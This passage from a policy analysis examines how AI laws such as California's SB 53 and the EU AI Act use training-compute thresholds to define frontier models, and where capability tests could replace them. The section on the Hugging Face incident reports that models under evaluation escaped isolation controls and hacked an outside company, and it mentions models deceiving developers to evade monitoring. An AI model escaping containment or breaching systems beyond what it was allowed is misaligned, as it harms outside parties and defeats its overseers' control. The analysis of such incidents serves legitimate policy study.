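The executive order did not specify whether the computing used to refine a model counted. Pistillo and Villalobos saw this as a loophole, because a developer could train a model to just below the threshold and then improve it with extensive further training. SB 1047 would have counted fine-tuning, which is further training on selected data, only if the starting model had been trained with more than 10^26 operations.

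SB 53 closed most of that gap. Its compute total must include "the original training run" and "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other material modifications" that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". New York's amended law uses the same words, and neither definition gives any other instructions on counting.

In its guidelines, the Commission goes much further and wants developers, as a general rule, to count all computing that contributed to the model's capabilities. The guidelines build on a recital in the AI Act that counts computing used for activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, fine-tuning and generating synthetic data (training material that a model produced). The Commission allows several exceptions to the general rule.

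| Computing used for | SB 53 | Commission's guidelines, for the 10^25 line |
|---|---|---|
| The main training run | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Counts | Counts |
| Producing synthetic data that stays private | Not mentioned | Counts, including discarded samples |
| Producing synthetic data that is publicly accessible | Not mentioned | Need not count |
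| Training a larger model to distill from | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Training separate models that score the main model's attempts | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Experiments that only teach the researchers something | Not mentioned | Need not count |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | Not mentioned | Need not count |

The computing used to generate discarded samples counts if anything from that work reached the finished model. If a model writes 100 practice problems and the developer trains on the best 10, the computing for all 100 counts, because the developer needed all of them to find the 10. If an experiment in producing data fails and the developer throws away the results, the computing it used does not have to be counted.

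That principle is sensible, but it can be hard to apply. Researchers may abandon a training run after three weeks and restart from the weights saved at the end of the second. Under the Commission's general rule, the first two weeks count and the third probably does not. An outsider who saw only the company's electricity bill could not tell how much of the compute to count.

### One model under two readings

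Suppose a company in California trains a new model with these amounts of computing:

| Stage | Operations | Narrow reading | Broad reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main training run | 8.0 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning | 1.2 × 10^25 | Counts | Counts |
| Producing private synthetic data for the main run | 1.1 × 10^25 | Does not count | Counts |
| Total | | 9.2 × 10^25 | 1.03 × 10^26 |

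The third figure assumes that an older model, using a trillion parameters for each token, wrote 5.5 trillion tokens of training text. Writing text requires only the forward calculation, which takes about two operations per parameter for each token, so the total is about 2 × 10^12 × (5.5 × 10^12) = 1.1 × 10^25 operations.

On the narrow reading, the law lists the compute that counts toward the total, and compute used to generate synthetic data is not on the list. The older model generated the data before the new model's training began, so that compute was not part of "the original training run". The new model therefore falls below the threshold on this reading.

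The broad reading counts the computing used to produce the text. The statute says the total "shall include" the listed items, and lawyers do not usually take "include" to introduce a complete list. The company also produced the text solely to train this model, so the computing was used for training it. On this reading the model is a frontier model, and if the company has no other model above the threshold, the law applies to the company for the first time.

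A lawyer could defend either reading, and a company would prefer the first. The European guidelines settle the same question in favor of counting. They don't bind the EU's courts, but developers there know which method the regulator will use. The US states could adopt similar guidance without changing the 10^26 figure.

### Models that another company modifies

A developer in Europe has to know whether its model is general-purpose before asking whether it poses systemic risk. The Commission considered it infeasible to list precisely the tasks such a model must be able to perform, so it chose an indicator. A model is presumed to be general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can either generate language or produce images or video from text.

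The figure came from a recital that treats models as general if they have at least a billion parameters and were trained on a large amount of data. The Commission first proposed 10^22, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025). It raised the number after deciding that its smaller reference models, which academics and nonprofits had trained for research, did not represent what the Act should cover.

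Its final list of examples shows that a model's size is only loosely related to its training compute. A model with 3.8 billion parameters falls below 10^23 floating-point operations because it was trained on only 3.3 trillion tokens, while one with 600 million parameters exceeds that threshold because it was trained on 36 trillion.

The compute threshold is only an indicator, and a model's actual capabilities can override it in either direction. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if it was trained with 10^24 operations, while a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. For this threshold, developers count only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters. Compute used to produce synthetic data counts only when they assess systemic risk.

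Many companies start from someone else's model and train it further. The Commission treats such a company as the provider of a new model, with its own duties, if the modification used more than a third of the original model's training compute. For the model of 3.6 × 10^25 operations above, the threshold is 1.2 × 10^25. The Commission's *General FAQ* says this happens only in exceptional circumstances.

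If the company can't find out or estimate how much compute the original model took, it uses a third of the relevant legal threshold instead, or about 3.3 × 10^24 for a model with systemic risk. A company that used 5 × 10^24 to modify the same model would therefore become a provider only if it could not find out or estimate the original figure.

Under the one-third rule, a model can also exceed the EU's threshold without any company being responsible for it as a model above that threshold. Suppose one company trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations and another trains it further with 2.5 × 10^24. The total is 1.05 × 10^25, but the second company is not a provider because it used less than a third of the original amount, and the first company does not have to count another company's work. If the first company had done all the training itself, it would have had to notify the Commission.

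SB 53 produces a similar result in a different way. Its definition of a frontier model could count an original training run by another company, but it defines a "frontier developer" as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough computing to meet the threshold. A small firm that adds a little training to a huge open model has not used that much itself, so it probably isn't a frontier developer. This exempts thousands of small firms, but it also means that two companies can together build a model over 10^26 operations without either having a duty to report on it.

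### Distillation and reuse

Distillation is the hardest case to count, because much of the student model's ability comes from the computing that went into its teacher. Suppose a company trains a teacher with 2 × 10^26 operations and keeps it private. The teacher, which uses a trillion parameters for each token, generates 10 trillion tokens. The company then trains a student with 70 billion parameters on those tokens.

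Training the student model itself takes 4.2 × 10^24 operations. Under the Commission's guidelines, the company need not count the compute used to train the teacher model, but it must count the compute used to generate the student's training text if that text stays private. This adds 2 × 10^25 operations and puts the student over the EU's threshold. If the company made the text publicly accessible, it would not have to count the compute used to generate it, and the student would be below the threshold. The Commission excludes public synthetic data because developers may be unable to tell it from other public data. That reason makes sense for text a developer finds online, but less sense for text it generated itself.

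In California, the student is under 10^26 operations if the teacher's training is left out. The company is still covered because of the teacher, so if it is large enough, it must publish a safety framework and report on risks from using the teacher internally. But the law requires a transparency report only for releasing a frontier model, so the company could release the student without one.

New York's original rule was meant for such cases, but at Clark's prices this student model would have cost about $3 million to train, less than the rule's $5 million threshold.

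Pistillo and Villalobos propose that a law either cover every distilled model whose teacher model exceeded the compute threshold, or lower the threshold for distilled models in proportion to the compute that distillation saves. They estimate that distillation reduces compute by up to a factor of ten, which would lower the thresholds for distilled models to as low as 10^25 operations in the United States and 10^24 in the European Union.

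The tenfold saving is best read as an upper limit. Part of the paper's evidence is that some student models are about a tenth the size of their teachers, but this does not show that they are equally capable. In one set of experiments the paper cites, the best distilled models matched ordinary ones with 60 percent less computing, a 2.5-fold saving. The larger savings in the paper include results from reinforcement learning, where new agents learned from earlier ones, and these may not carry over to language models.

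Model expansion, in which developers add untrained parameters to a finished model and continue training, raises a similar problem. In experiments, it saved between 20 and 76 percent of the computing needed to train the larger model from scratch. The Commission's later guidelines count the computing behind any weights a developer reuses, so a company cannot avoid the compute threshold by splitting its training into two stages. But the guidelines do not adjust for the computing saved, so an expanded model can be as capable as one over the threshold and still count as under it.

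Pistillo and Villalobos would count less fine-tuning compute than SB 53 does. They would ignore fine-tuning until it exceeds 15 percent of the compute used in the original training, and most fine-tuning uses under 1 percent. They chose this threshold because, under a standard scaling law, about 14 percent more training compute lowers a model's prediction error by 2 percent, the smallest change that is statistically clear. But they also cite a case in which 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute greatly improved performance on particular tasks. Developers have since put much more compute into reinforcement learning, which makes California's decision to count all of it look safer.

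Their last proposal concerns inference, which none of these laws counts. They estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times as much computing on each request can replace about 100 times as much training. They would therefore treat a model trained with 10^24 operations as if it had taken 10^26 when it uses that much extra computing per request. But users often decide how long a model works on a question, so the same weights could be above the threshold for one customer and below it for another. Such adjustments also change what the law measures. A developer can count operations from its own records, but to apply a multiplier it has to estimate how capable the model would have been if trained or used differently.

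## Whether training compute still identifies the most capable models

A correct count of training operations helps a regulator only if the models with the highest counts are also the ones that most need regulating. That was roughly true in 2023, when the White House and the EU chose their thresholds. In December 2026 Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it had released that year took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some of the world's most capable models.

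### The argument for compute thresholds

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defended compute as the best available measure for picking out models that deserve a regulator's attention. A statute with a fixed threshold depends on four premises:

1. More capable general-purpose models are more dangerous.
2. More training compute makes a model more capable.
3. Developers can measure training compute early and cheaply, and outsiders can check it.
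4. The relation between compute and capability stays stable for long enough that a legislature can write a number into law.

Heim and Koessler argue for the first three. Their case doesn't depend on the fourth, because they advise regulators to update the thresholds as the technology changes and to add other measures. The fourth becomes necessary when a legislature writes 10^26 operations into a statute and gives nobody the power to change it.

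The first premise relies on many abilities being dual-use. A model that can find security flaws for a network's owner can also find them for an intruder. Abilities also tend to improve together, so a model that is better at mathematics is usually better at programming. The premise has exceptions, because a model trained only on DNA sequences may be dangerous without being capable of much else, and a general model is more dangerous with its safeguards switched off, even though its abilities are the same.

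The second premise holds best for models that one developer builds with the same methods. If a developer trains two models the same way but uses ten times as much compute for one, that model will almost certainly be more capable. The premise is much weaker for models from different developers or different years, which a legal threshold has to sort.

Compute has a clear advantage over capability tests on the third premise, because a developer can forecast a model's training compute before there is a model to test. Outsiders have found compute harder to check than supporters of thresholds hoped. Analysts have to estimate it from public information, and Anthropic says their estimates for its models have usually been too high. To verify the figure, a regulator would need the developer's records.

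### Hooker's critique

Sara Hooker, then head of the AI company Cohere's research lab, disputed the second and fourth premises in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changing fast, and that governments had adopted thresholds without explaining why danger would begin at those levels. The American threshold was based on a prediction about models that did not yet exist.

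Part of Hooker's evidence was that small new models often beat large older ones. Falcon 180B, released in 2023 with 180 billion parameters, soon scored lower on a public leaderboard than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion. Comparing the models by size exaggerates the problem for compute thresholds, because Llama was trained on far more text. At six operations per parameter per token, training took about 3.8 × 10^24 operations for Falcon (3.5 trillion tokens) and about 7.2 × 10^23 for Llama (15 trillion tokens). Llama was less than a twentieth of Falcon's size but used about a fifth of its compute. A fivefold reduction within a year is still large enough to put two equally good models on opposite sides of a threshold.

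Hooker also objected that thresholds ignore harms small models can cause, such as discrimination in automated decisions. This objection is weaker against laws like SB 53, which are meant to prevent catastrophes. A legislature can address discrimination in a separate law with no compute threshold.

### Compute as a first filter

Heim and Koessler accept that compute is an imperfect proxy for risk. They recommend it only as a first filter to identify models that might be dangerous, so that regulators can require developers to report and test them. The tests would then determine what further precautions each model needs. On this view, it matters little if the filter catches some harmless models, because testing will clear them.

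Using compute as a filter to select models for testing deals well with over-inclusion, but not with under-inclusion, because models below the threshold are never tested. A regulator therefore has to set the threshold low and keep lowering it as training becomes more efficient, and has to accept many false alarms.

The laws also differ in how closely they follow this advice. The EU lets regulators reassess models above or below its threshold, while California does not. But California's SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish plans and report incidents, which is close to the light scrutiny that Heim and Koessler thought a threshold could justify.

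### How fast training becomes more efficient

To estimate how fast algorithms improve, researchers need to compare models from different years. This is difficult because developers stop using a benchmark, or standard test, once leading models score close to 100 percent on it, so old and new models have often taken different tests. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put them on a single scale. They gave each model m a capability C and each benchmark b a difficulty D and a slope α, and fitted these numbers so that the formula

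score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

came as close as possible to the published results. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50 percent, and with a slope of 1, a model two points above the difficulty scores 88 percent.

The method works because some models have scores on more than one benchmark. If an old model and an intermediate one both have scores on an easy benchmark, and the intermediate one and a new one both have scores on a hard benchmark, the researchers can compare the old model with the new one even though they have no benchmark in common. They can then look at how much training compute older and newer models needed to reach the same capability.

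Ho and colleagues estimate that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. The older research found a doubling every nine months, which is about 2.5-fold a year. The table applies both rates to a capability that takes 10^26 operations today.

| Years from now | Operations needed at 2.5-fold a year | Operations needed at sixfold a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4.0 × 10^25 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
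| 2 | 1.6 × 10^25 | 2.8 × 10^24 |
| 3 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 4.6 × 10^23 |

If the compute needed to match a given model falls sixfold a year, a developer can match today's model with a tenth of the compute after about 15 months. Many bills take longer than that to pass and come into force.

The sixfold rate depends partly on outsiders' estimates of how much compute commercial models used. If those estimates are too high for recent models in general, as Anthropic says they are for its own, efficiency has been improving faster than that rate.

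The rate probably also differs between small and large training runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, points out that many new methods help large runs more than small ones. In Davidson's invented example, a mixture-of-experts design improves efficiency by a factor of only 1.1 at 10^20 operations but 4 at 10^25. A method that saves five-sixths of the compute in a run of 10^26 may save much less in a run of 10^24, so in the lower rows of the table, the compute needed for a given capability may fall more slowly than the sixfold column implies.

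### Computing after training

A trained model can also do better work if it uses more compute on each task, and none of the compute thresholds count that. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, compared a small model given extra compute on each mathematics problem with a model about 14 times larger without it, keeping total compute equal. On problems the small model could sometimes solve unaided, the extra compute could make it better than the large one. On the hardest problems, the extra compute helped little, and it was better to use the compute for training.

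Another way to use inference compute is to let a model try repeatedly. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, gave an open model a set of real software bugs to fix. The model fixed 15.9 percent with one attempt per bug and 56 percent with 250 attempts per bug. The best system at the time fixed 43 percent with a single attempt.

This method requires a way to recognize success, which is possible for mathematical proofs, software repairs and break-ins. Suppose a model has a 2 percent chance of breaking into a certain network each time it tries. If its attempts were independent, its chance of getting in at least once in 100 attempts would be 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent. Suppose also that the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token and writes a million tokens per attempt. The 100 attempts would take about 2 × 10^19 operations, which is 1/500,000 of the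 compute for a training run of 10^25 operations. In practice the gain would be smaller, because a model often fails repeatedly for the same reason and so its attempts are not independent.

Reasoning models made it common to use extra compute at inference, when a model is answering. Epoch AI, a research institute, scores models on an index built with Ho and colleagues' method. According to its *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best score has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as in the two years before, and the change came at about the time reasoning models appeared. Inference compute is only part of the explanation, because developers also began to use much more reinforcement learning, which counts toward the training compute thresholds.

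A regulator could address the gap without counting inference compute by requiring developers to test a model with as much computing per task as a determined user might buy. But this would help only with models the law already covers, and a model trained with modest compute may need testing most when users can spend heavily on running it.

### Why a fixed threshold errs in both directions

The compute used in the largest training runs also grew roughly fourfold a year for more than a decade. Suppose the largest run uses 10^26 operations, and this growth continues while efficiency improves sixfold a year.

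| Years from now | Largest training run | Compute needed to match today's best model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 1 | 4 × 10^26 | 1.7 × 10^25 |
| 2 | 1.6 × 10^27 | 2.8 × 10^24 |

After two years, the largest training run would use almost 600 times as much compute as training a model that matches today's best. A threshold fixed at 10^26 therefore suits neither a law meant for the few most advanced models nor one meant for every model with a certain dangerous ability. The threshold should rise toward the compute used in the largest run if the law is meant for the most advanced models, and fall toward the compute needed to match today's best model if it is meant for all models with the dangerous ability.

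There is a case for keeping the law focused on frontier models. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023), Pilz, Heim and Brown argued that better algorithms let more people build models with a given ability, but also let the companies with the most compute reach new abilities first. Those companies will therefore usually be the first to discover a new danger, which gives society some time to prepare before others can build models with the same abilities. For example, by the time a small firm has a model that can find flaws in old software, defenders may already have used better models to fix those flaws.

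The case for raising the compute threshold as the frontier advances depends on people being able to prepare for the danger. That is a reasonable hope for software flaws, but much less so for help with making a pathogen, because vaccines and treatments take far longer to develop than software patches. If the threshold rose, the law would stop covering models that can give such help just as more people became able to build them.

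A fixed compute threshold can cover a weaker model and miss a stronger one trained in the same month, because some developers use compute more efficiently than others. Suppose a leading developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations, and another company, whose methods are a year behind, uses 1.1 × 10^26. If methods become six times as efficient each year, the second company's model is only as capable as one the leader could have trained with about 1.8 × 10^25 operations, a fifth of what the leader used. SB 53, which sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, would cover only the weaker model. Lowering the threshold could cover both models, but no compute threshold could cover the stronger one alone.

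### Forecasts of how many models will qualify

Most analysts expected compute thresholds to cover too many models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, projected how much compute the world would use for training and then divided it among models of different sizes, following the pattern of past years. They gave 90 percent ranges for the number of models that would exceed each threshold by the end of 2028:

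- 103 to 306 models above the EU's threshold of 10^25
- 45 to 148 models above 10^26

They also expected the number of new models above each fixed threshold to grow every year. If a law instead covered models trained with at least a tenth as much compute as the largest training run so far, their median forecast was that 14 to 16 new models would qualify each year through 2028.

Epoch AI similarly projected that the number of notable models trained with more than 10^26 operations would grow from about 10 by 2026 to more than 200 by 2030. It noted that the true numbers could be higher, because its data are less likely to include models far behind the frontier. It concluded that regulators would have to either cope with many models or raise the threshold over time. *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025), a guide to SB 53 by the law firm Orrick, warned of the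 same "scope creep".

Both forecasts assumed that developers would use their growing supply of compute for ever larger training runs. They counted models by the number of operations used in training, so they could not show how many of the counted models would be dangerous or how many dangerous models would be left out of the count. They also relied on public estimates of past training runs, and the forecasts would be too high if those estimates were too high.

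### Anthropic's disclosure

Developers usually keep their training compute secret for competitive reasons. However, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published on December 4 by Anthropic's chief science officer, reports that most Claude models released in 2026 were trained with under 10^26 operations. It attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. The same day, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss some highly capable models, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026).

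In *backslashN's Shortform*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, backslashN (2026) reported that McCandlish also confirmed that the totals include reinforcement learning and other training after pretraining. This rules out the simplest explanation, that Anthropic had left out a large part of the training. backslashN argued that the figures were bad news for proposed international agreements to control AI by monitoring large computing clusters, because dangerous models might soon need less compute than anyone was monitoring.

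In a reply there, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that "most" allows exceptions, and that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may well have exceeded 10^26. If so, SB 53 covers Anthropic because of those models, but the company could still release its smaller models without a transparency report, even those that were more capable than most competitors' best models.

Compute still matters despite the disclosure. Kaplan called it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that the company spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At the prices Clark assumed, a run of 10^26 operations costs about $69 million, so such runs could account for only a small share of that spending. Much of the rest goes to serving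 customers and running experiments.

Those experiments help explain why the final runs can be so small. Researchers need compute to find out which of their ideas work. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which progress in software is proportional to

(research labor)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

In this model, doubling research compute alone speeds up progress by about 37 percent. Tadepalli concludes that, once growth in research compute is included, AI's own contribution accounts for less than half of Anthropic's recent acceleration, and that this favors regulating research compute. The exponents are assumptions, but Tadepalli says the conclusion does not depend on the exact equation. If the general picture is right, a company can use enormous amounts of uncounted compute to discover better methods, and then apply them to train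 a model below the legal threshold.

### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards in a cybersecurity evaluation when they got past the controls meant to isolate them. SB 53 did not require OpenAI to report the incident, but the company disclosed it voluntarily.

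People have given different reasons why the law did not apply. McCandlish blamed the compute threshold. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) explains in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that companies generally have to report such incidents when they lead to injuries or damages. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state said the hack did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold. The state's statement is consistent with either reason.

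SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report. Each must involve a frontier model or a catastrophic risk from one, so the compute threshold applies to all four.

| Reportable incident | Did the hack qualify, if the models were frontier models? |
|---|---|
| Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them, and this causes death or bodily injury | No, since nobody reported an injury |
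| A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm | No, the harm was far too small |
| The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury | No, the models escaped control but nobody reported an injury |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

The statute in the second row sets a very high threshold for catastrophe. According to National Law Review, a single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage.

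The fourth row requires no injury, so OpenAI might have had to report under it. But it excludes deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI could say that the models escaped during an evaluation. A regulator could answer that OpenAI designed the evaluation to test hacking, not to test whether the models would escape OpenAI's own controls. They could also disagree about whether the models deceived anyone or merely found a hole in the system, and about whether the escape showed that a catastrophe had become more likely.

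The definition of an incident therefore probably excluded the hack, even if the models were trained with more than 10^26 operations. If they were trained with fewer, the compute threshold would also have excluded it, however much harm they did. McCandlish's account implies that they were trained with fewer, but McCandlish also said that Anthropic cannot know other developers' training figures. The compute threshold may be a second reason the hack was excluded, but only OpenAI's records could confirm this.

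SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report certain incidents that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if no one was injured. These included cases where a model acted autonomously without a user's request. Pho reports that Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote both bills, has called the narrower law, SB 53, a mistake. But SB 1047 used the same compute threshold as SB 53 and added a cost condition, so it also would not have covered the hack if the models fell below the threshold.

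In August, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to frontier models during training and evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for conduct that could get past another organization's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). If "frontier model" still meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the new duty would not cover many capable models.

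California's official review found that the problem went well beyond one company. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) cites dozens of recent incidents in which models had escaped from test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. The review's recommendations, released on November 18, include broader incident reporting, which would address the definition of an incident, and baseline standards for all AI companies, which would make coverage depend less on a compute threshold.

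### Whether to lower the threshold to 10^25

Anthropic called a threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53 in 2025. Since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25 for models from large developers. IT之家 reports that McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most other companies, because Anthropic believes it trains more efficiently than they do. Anthropic deserves some credit for asking for more regulation of itself, although the claim that its training is unusually efficient is also good publicity with customers and investors.

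David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that a lower threshold would hurt smaller firms. This objection has some force because 10^25 operations cost about $7 million at Clark's prices, which many startups can afford. Compliance costs are a greater burden for a startup than for a company with thousands of employees. Darren Kimura, a technology executive, similarly told Quiroz-Gutierrez that OpenAI could more easily afford the security measures its proposal would require than its competitors could.

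But Anthropic proposed the lower threshold only for large developers. If California kept its present definition of "large", a startup that trained a model with 2 × 10^25 operations would be exempt until its annual revenue passed $500 million. However, SB 53 also places lighter duties on frontier developers below that revenue. Replacing 10^26 with 10^25 in the definition of a frontier model would extend those duties to small firms, and Sacks's objection would apply. A separate threshold for large developers would avoid this.

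Large developers should have little extra work. Those that sell general-purpose models in Europe already have to work out whether their models exceed 10^25 FLOP, although the counting rules there are stricter. Kumar and Manning's ranges suggest that the lower threshold would cover roughly twice as many models by the end of 2028, and most of the extra paperwork would fall on companies that already publish safety frameworks.

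A lower threshold would also give California a better first filter, since it would catch more of the efficient models that the 10^26 threshold misses. It would not account for inference compute, and if efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the legislature would have to lower the threshold again about 15 months later.

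## Defining models by what they can do

A law could define the models it covers by a dangerous ability instead of by training compute. A model that can break into a bank's network would then be covered whether its training took 10^24 operations or 10^26, so more efficient training would not exempt it. But applying such a definition requires a test for the ability, and several good tests have become too easy for AI models within a year or two.

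### Absolute and relative tests

A capability-based definition can be absolute or relative. An absolute test covers every model that can do a particular thing, such as giving a novice real help with a biological attack. A relative test covers every model that performs about as well as the best models of its time, whatever those models can do. President Biden's executive order leaned toward an absolute test, since it referred to models that perform well at tasks posing a serious risk to security. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses a relative test, which counts general-purpose systems as frontier systems if their performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art.

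A threshold set relative to the best model and a fixed threshold can treat the same model differently. Suppose researchers score all models on one scale, and the best score rises by 15 points a year. Model A ties for the best score, 150, when it is released, and trials show that it can help a novice with a serious attack. Its weights never change. One law covers any model within 10 points of the best, so it stops covering Model A within a year. Another covers any model that scores at least 150, the level at which this ability appears, so it continues to cover Model A.

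| Years after release | Best model | Model A | Typical free model | Relative test covers A? | Absolute test covers A? | Absolute test covers the free model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 150 | 120 | Yes | Yes | No |
| 1 | 165 | 150 | 135 | No | Yes | No |
| 2 | 180 | 150 | 150 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 3 | 195 | 150 | 165 | No | Yes | Yes |

After a year, the relative test no longer covers Model A, though the model can give exactly as much help as before. A rival's new release is enough to raise the threshold, even if Model A's developer does nothing. After two years, the absolute test covers the typical free model. Soon it covers nearly every general-purpose model in use, applying duties that legislators designed for a handful of large companies.

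As with a compute threshold that rises over time, which test gives the wrong result depends on how well people have prepared. If defenses have made the models' help useless, the absolute test covers too many models; if not, the relative test covers too few.

Still, a relative test can cover models with dangers that legislators didn't think to list in an absolute test, because new abilities tend to appear first in the leading models. A statute could use a relative test to put the newest models under scrutiny and an absolute test to keep a model covered once somebody has found a listed danger in it.

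### High-impact capabilities in the AI Act

Article 3(64) of the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that "match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced" general-purpose models. This test is relative and has no stated margin. On a strict reading, a model slightly behind the leading models in every capability would not qualify, while Brundage and colleagues' definition would include it for a year. The Act also doesn't settle whether the most advanced models include those a company uses internally but has not released.

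The presumption at 10^25 operations spares regulators from having to apply this definition to every model. The definition matters when the Commission considers designating a model below the compute threshold, or when a provider disputes the presumption. For a designation, the Commission has to decide whether the model has capabilities or an impact equivalent to the high-impact ones, with regard to seven criteria in Annex XIII:

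- the number of parameters
- the quality or size of the training data
- training compute, or stand-ins for it such as cost, time or energy use
- the kinds of input and output, such as text, images or biological sequences
- benchmarks and evaluations, including how many tasks the model can do without more training, how autonomous it is and what tools it can use
- its reach in the EU market, which the Act presumes to be high once at least 10,000 registered business users there have access
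- the number of registered end users

Only the fifth criterion directly concerns what the model can do. The first three describe what goes into making it, and the last two describe how many people use it. The Act doesn't assign weights to any of them. The last two could keep an older model under the stricter rules after more advanced models appear, but the number of users is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, because a model with few users might still help one of them with an attack.

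A provider whose model passes 10^25 operations must notify the Commission, and can argue in the notice that the model "exceptionally" poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments insufficiently substantiated, the model keeps its systemic-risk status. A provider whose model the Commission has designated can ask for a reassessment after six months, but must give objective, detailed and new reasons.

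This procedure suits a company whose model performs poorly despite using a lot of compute. If the model took 3 × 10^25 operations to train but scores far below the leaders, its benchmark results make a reasonable case for exempting it. But the developer of Model A could submit similar results a year after launch, when its model would also be well behind. The Commission could refuse, arguing that the Act requires the provider to show that its model poses no systemic risk, and that a model that helps with attacks still poses one. The rebuttal would then use an absolute test, although the Act defines high-impact capabilities purely by comparison with other models.

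### How evaluators measure capability

The easiest measure to use is a benchmark, since any developer can run one in a day and anyone with access to the model can repeat it. But a benchmark covers a narrow range of difficulty, so every leading model would soon be on the same side of a legal threshold based on a single one.

A composite index lasts longer because its makers can add hard benchmarks as the easy ones saturate. One example is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on Ho and colleagues' method of putting models tested on different benchmarks on one scale. Epoch AI gives Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro a score of 144.6 in March 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5 a score of 150.0 that August, and GPT-5.4 Pro a score of 158.6 in March 2026. Differences between closely ranked models are often within the margin of error. A legal threshold of 156 would fall within the uncertainty ranges of both GPT-5.2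 Pro (153.0 to 157.2) and GPT-5.3 Codex (153.7 to 159.7), so OpenAI could not be sure whether either model was above it.

The scores are also meaningful only within one version of the index. Anthropic's own version uses hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. According to a reference page titled *Epoch AI*, its scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because too few tests connect the two sets of data. A high score does not guarantee useful work either. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's staff. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its index.

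METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, uses a measure that is easier to interpret. It pays professionals to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and records how long they take. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve of the form

chance of success = σ(β × (log₂ h − log₂ t))

where t is the time a human expert needs and β says how sharply the agent's success falls as tasks get longer. The number h is the agent's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. Suppose h is five hours and β is 0.6. The agent then has an 80 percent chance on a one-hour task and a 35 percent chance on a ten-hour one. A statute would therefore have to specify a reliability as well as a length, because this agent has a five-hour horizon at 50 percent and a one-hour horizon at 80 percent.

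The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long the agent works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* also warns that horizons vary greatly between fields, and that agents do worse on the messier tasks that make up most jobs. A law that relied on the software horizon could miss a model whose dangerous capabilities are in biology.

The most direct evidence of whether a model poses a specific danger comes from trials with people. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, describes trials in which novices attempt a simulation of key steps in an attack, some with a model and some without. The result is the difference between the two groups' success rates. If 4 of 40 people succeed without the model and 10 of 40 succeed with it, the gain is 15 percentage points. With groups that small, the uncertainty range runs from about −1 to 31 points, so the model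 might have made no difference. With 200 people in each group, the same rates would give a range of about 8 to 22 points. Few developers can run a trial that large for every new model.

Trials can also compare two models. In METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), researchers randomly assigned participants to work with either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6 and gave everyone eight hours to make the same training program run faster. Those with Fable 5 reached the other group's eight-hour result in about 4.4 hours, or 1.8 times as fast. METR can repeat the comparison with later models because the task is fixed, but one programming task is a small sample of research.

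### How saturation defeats a legal threshold

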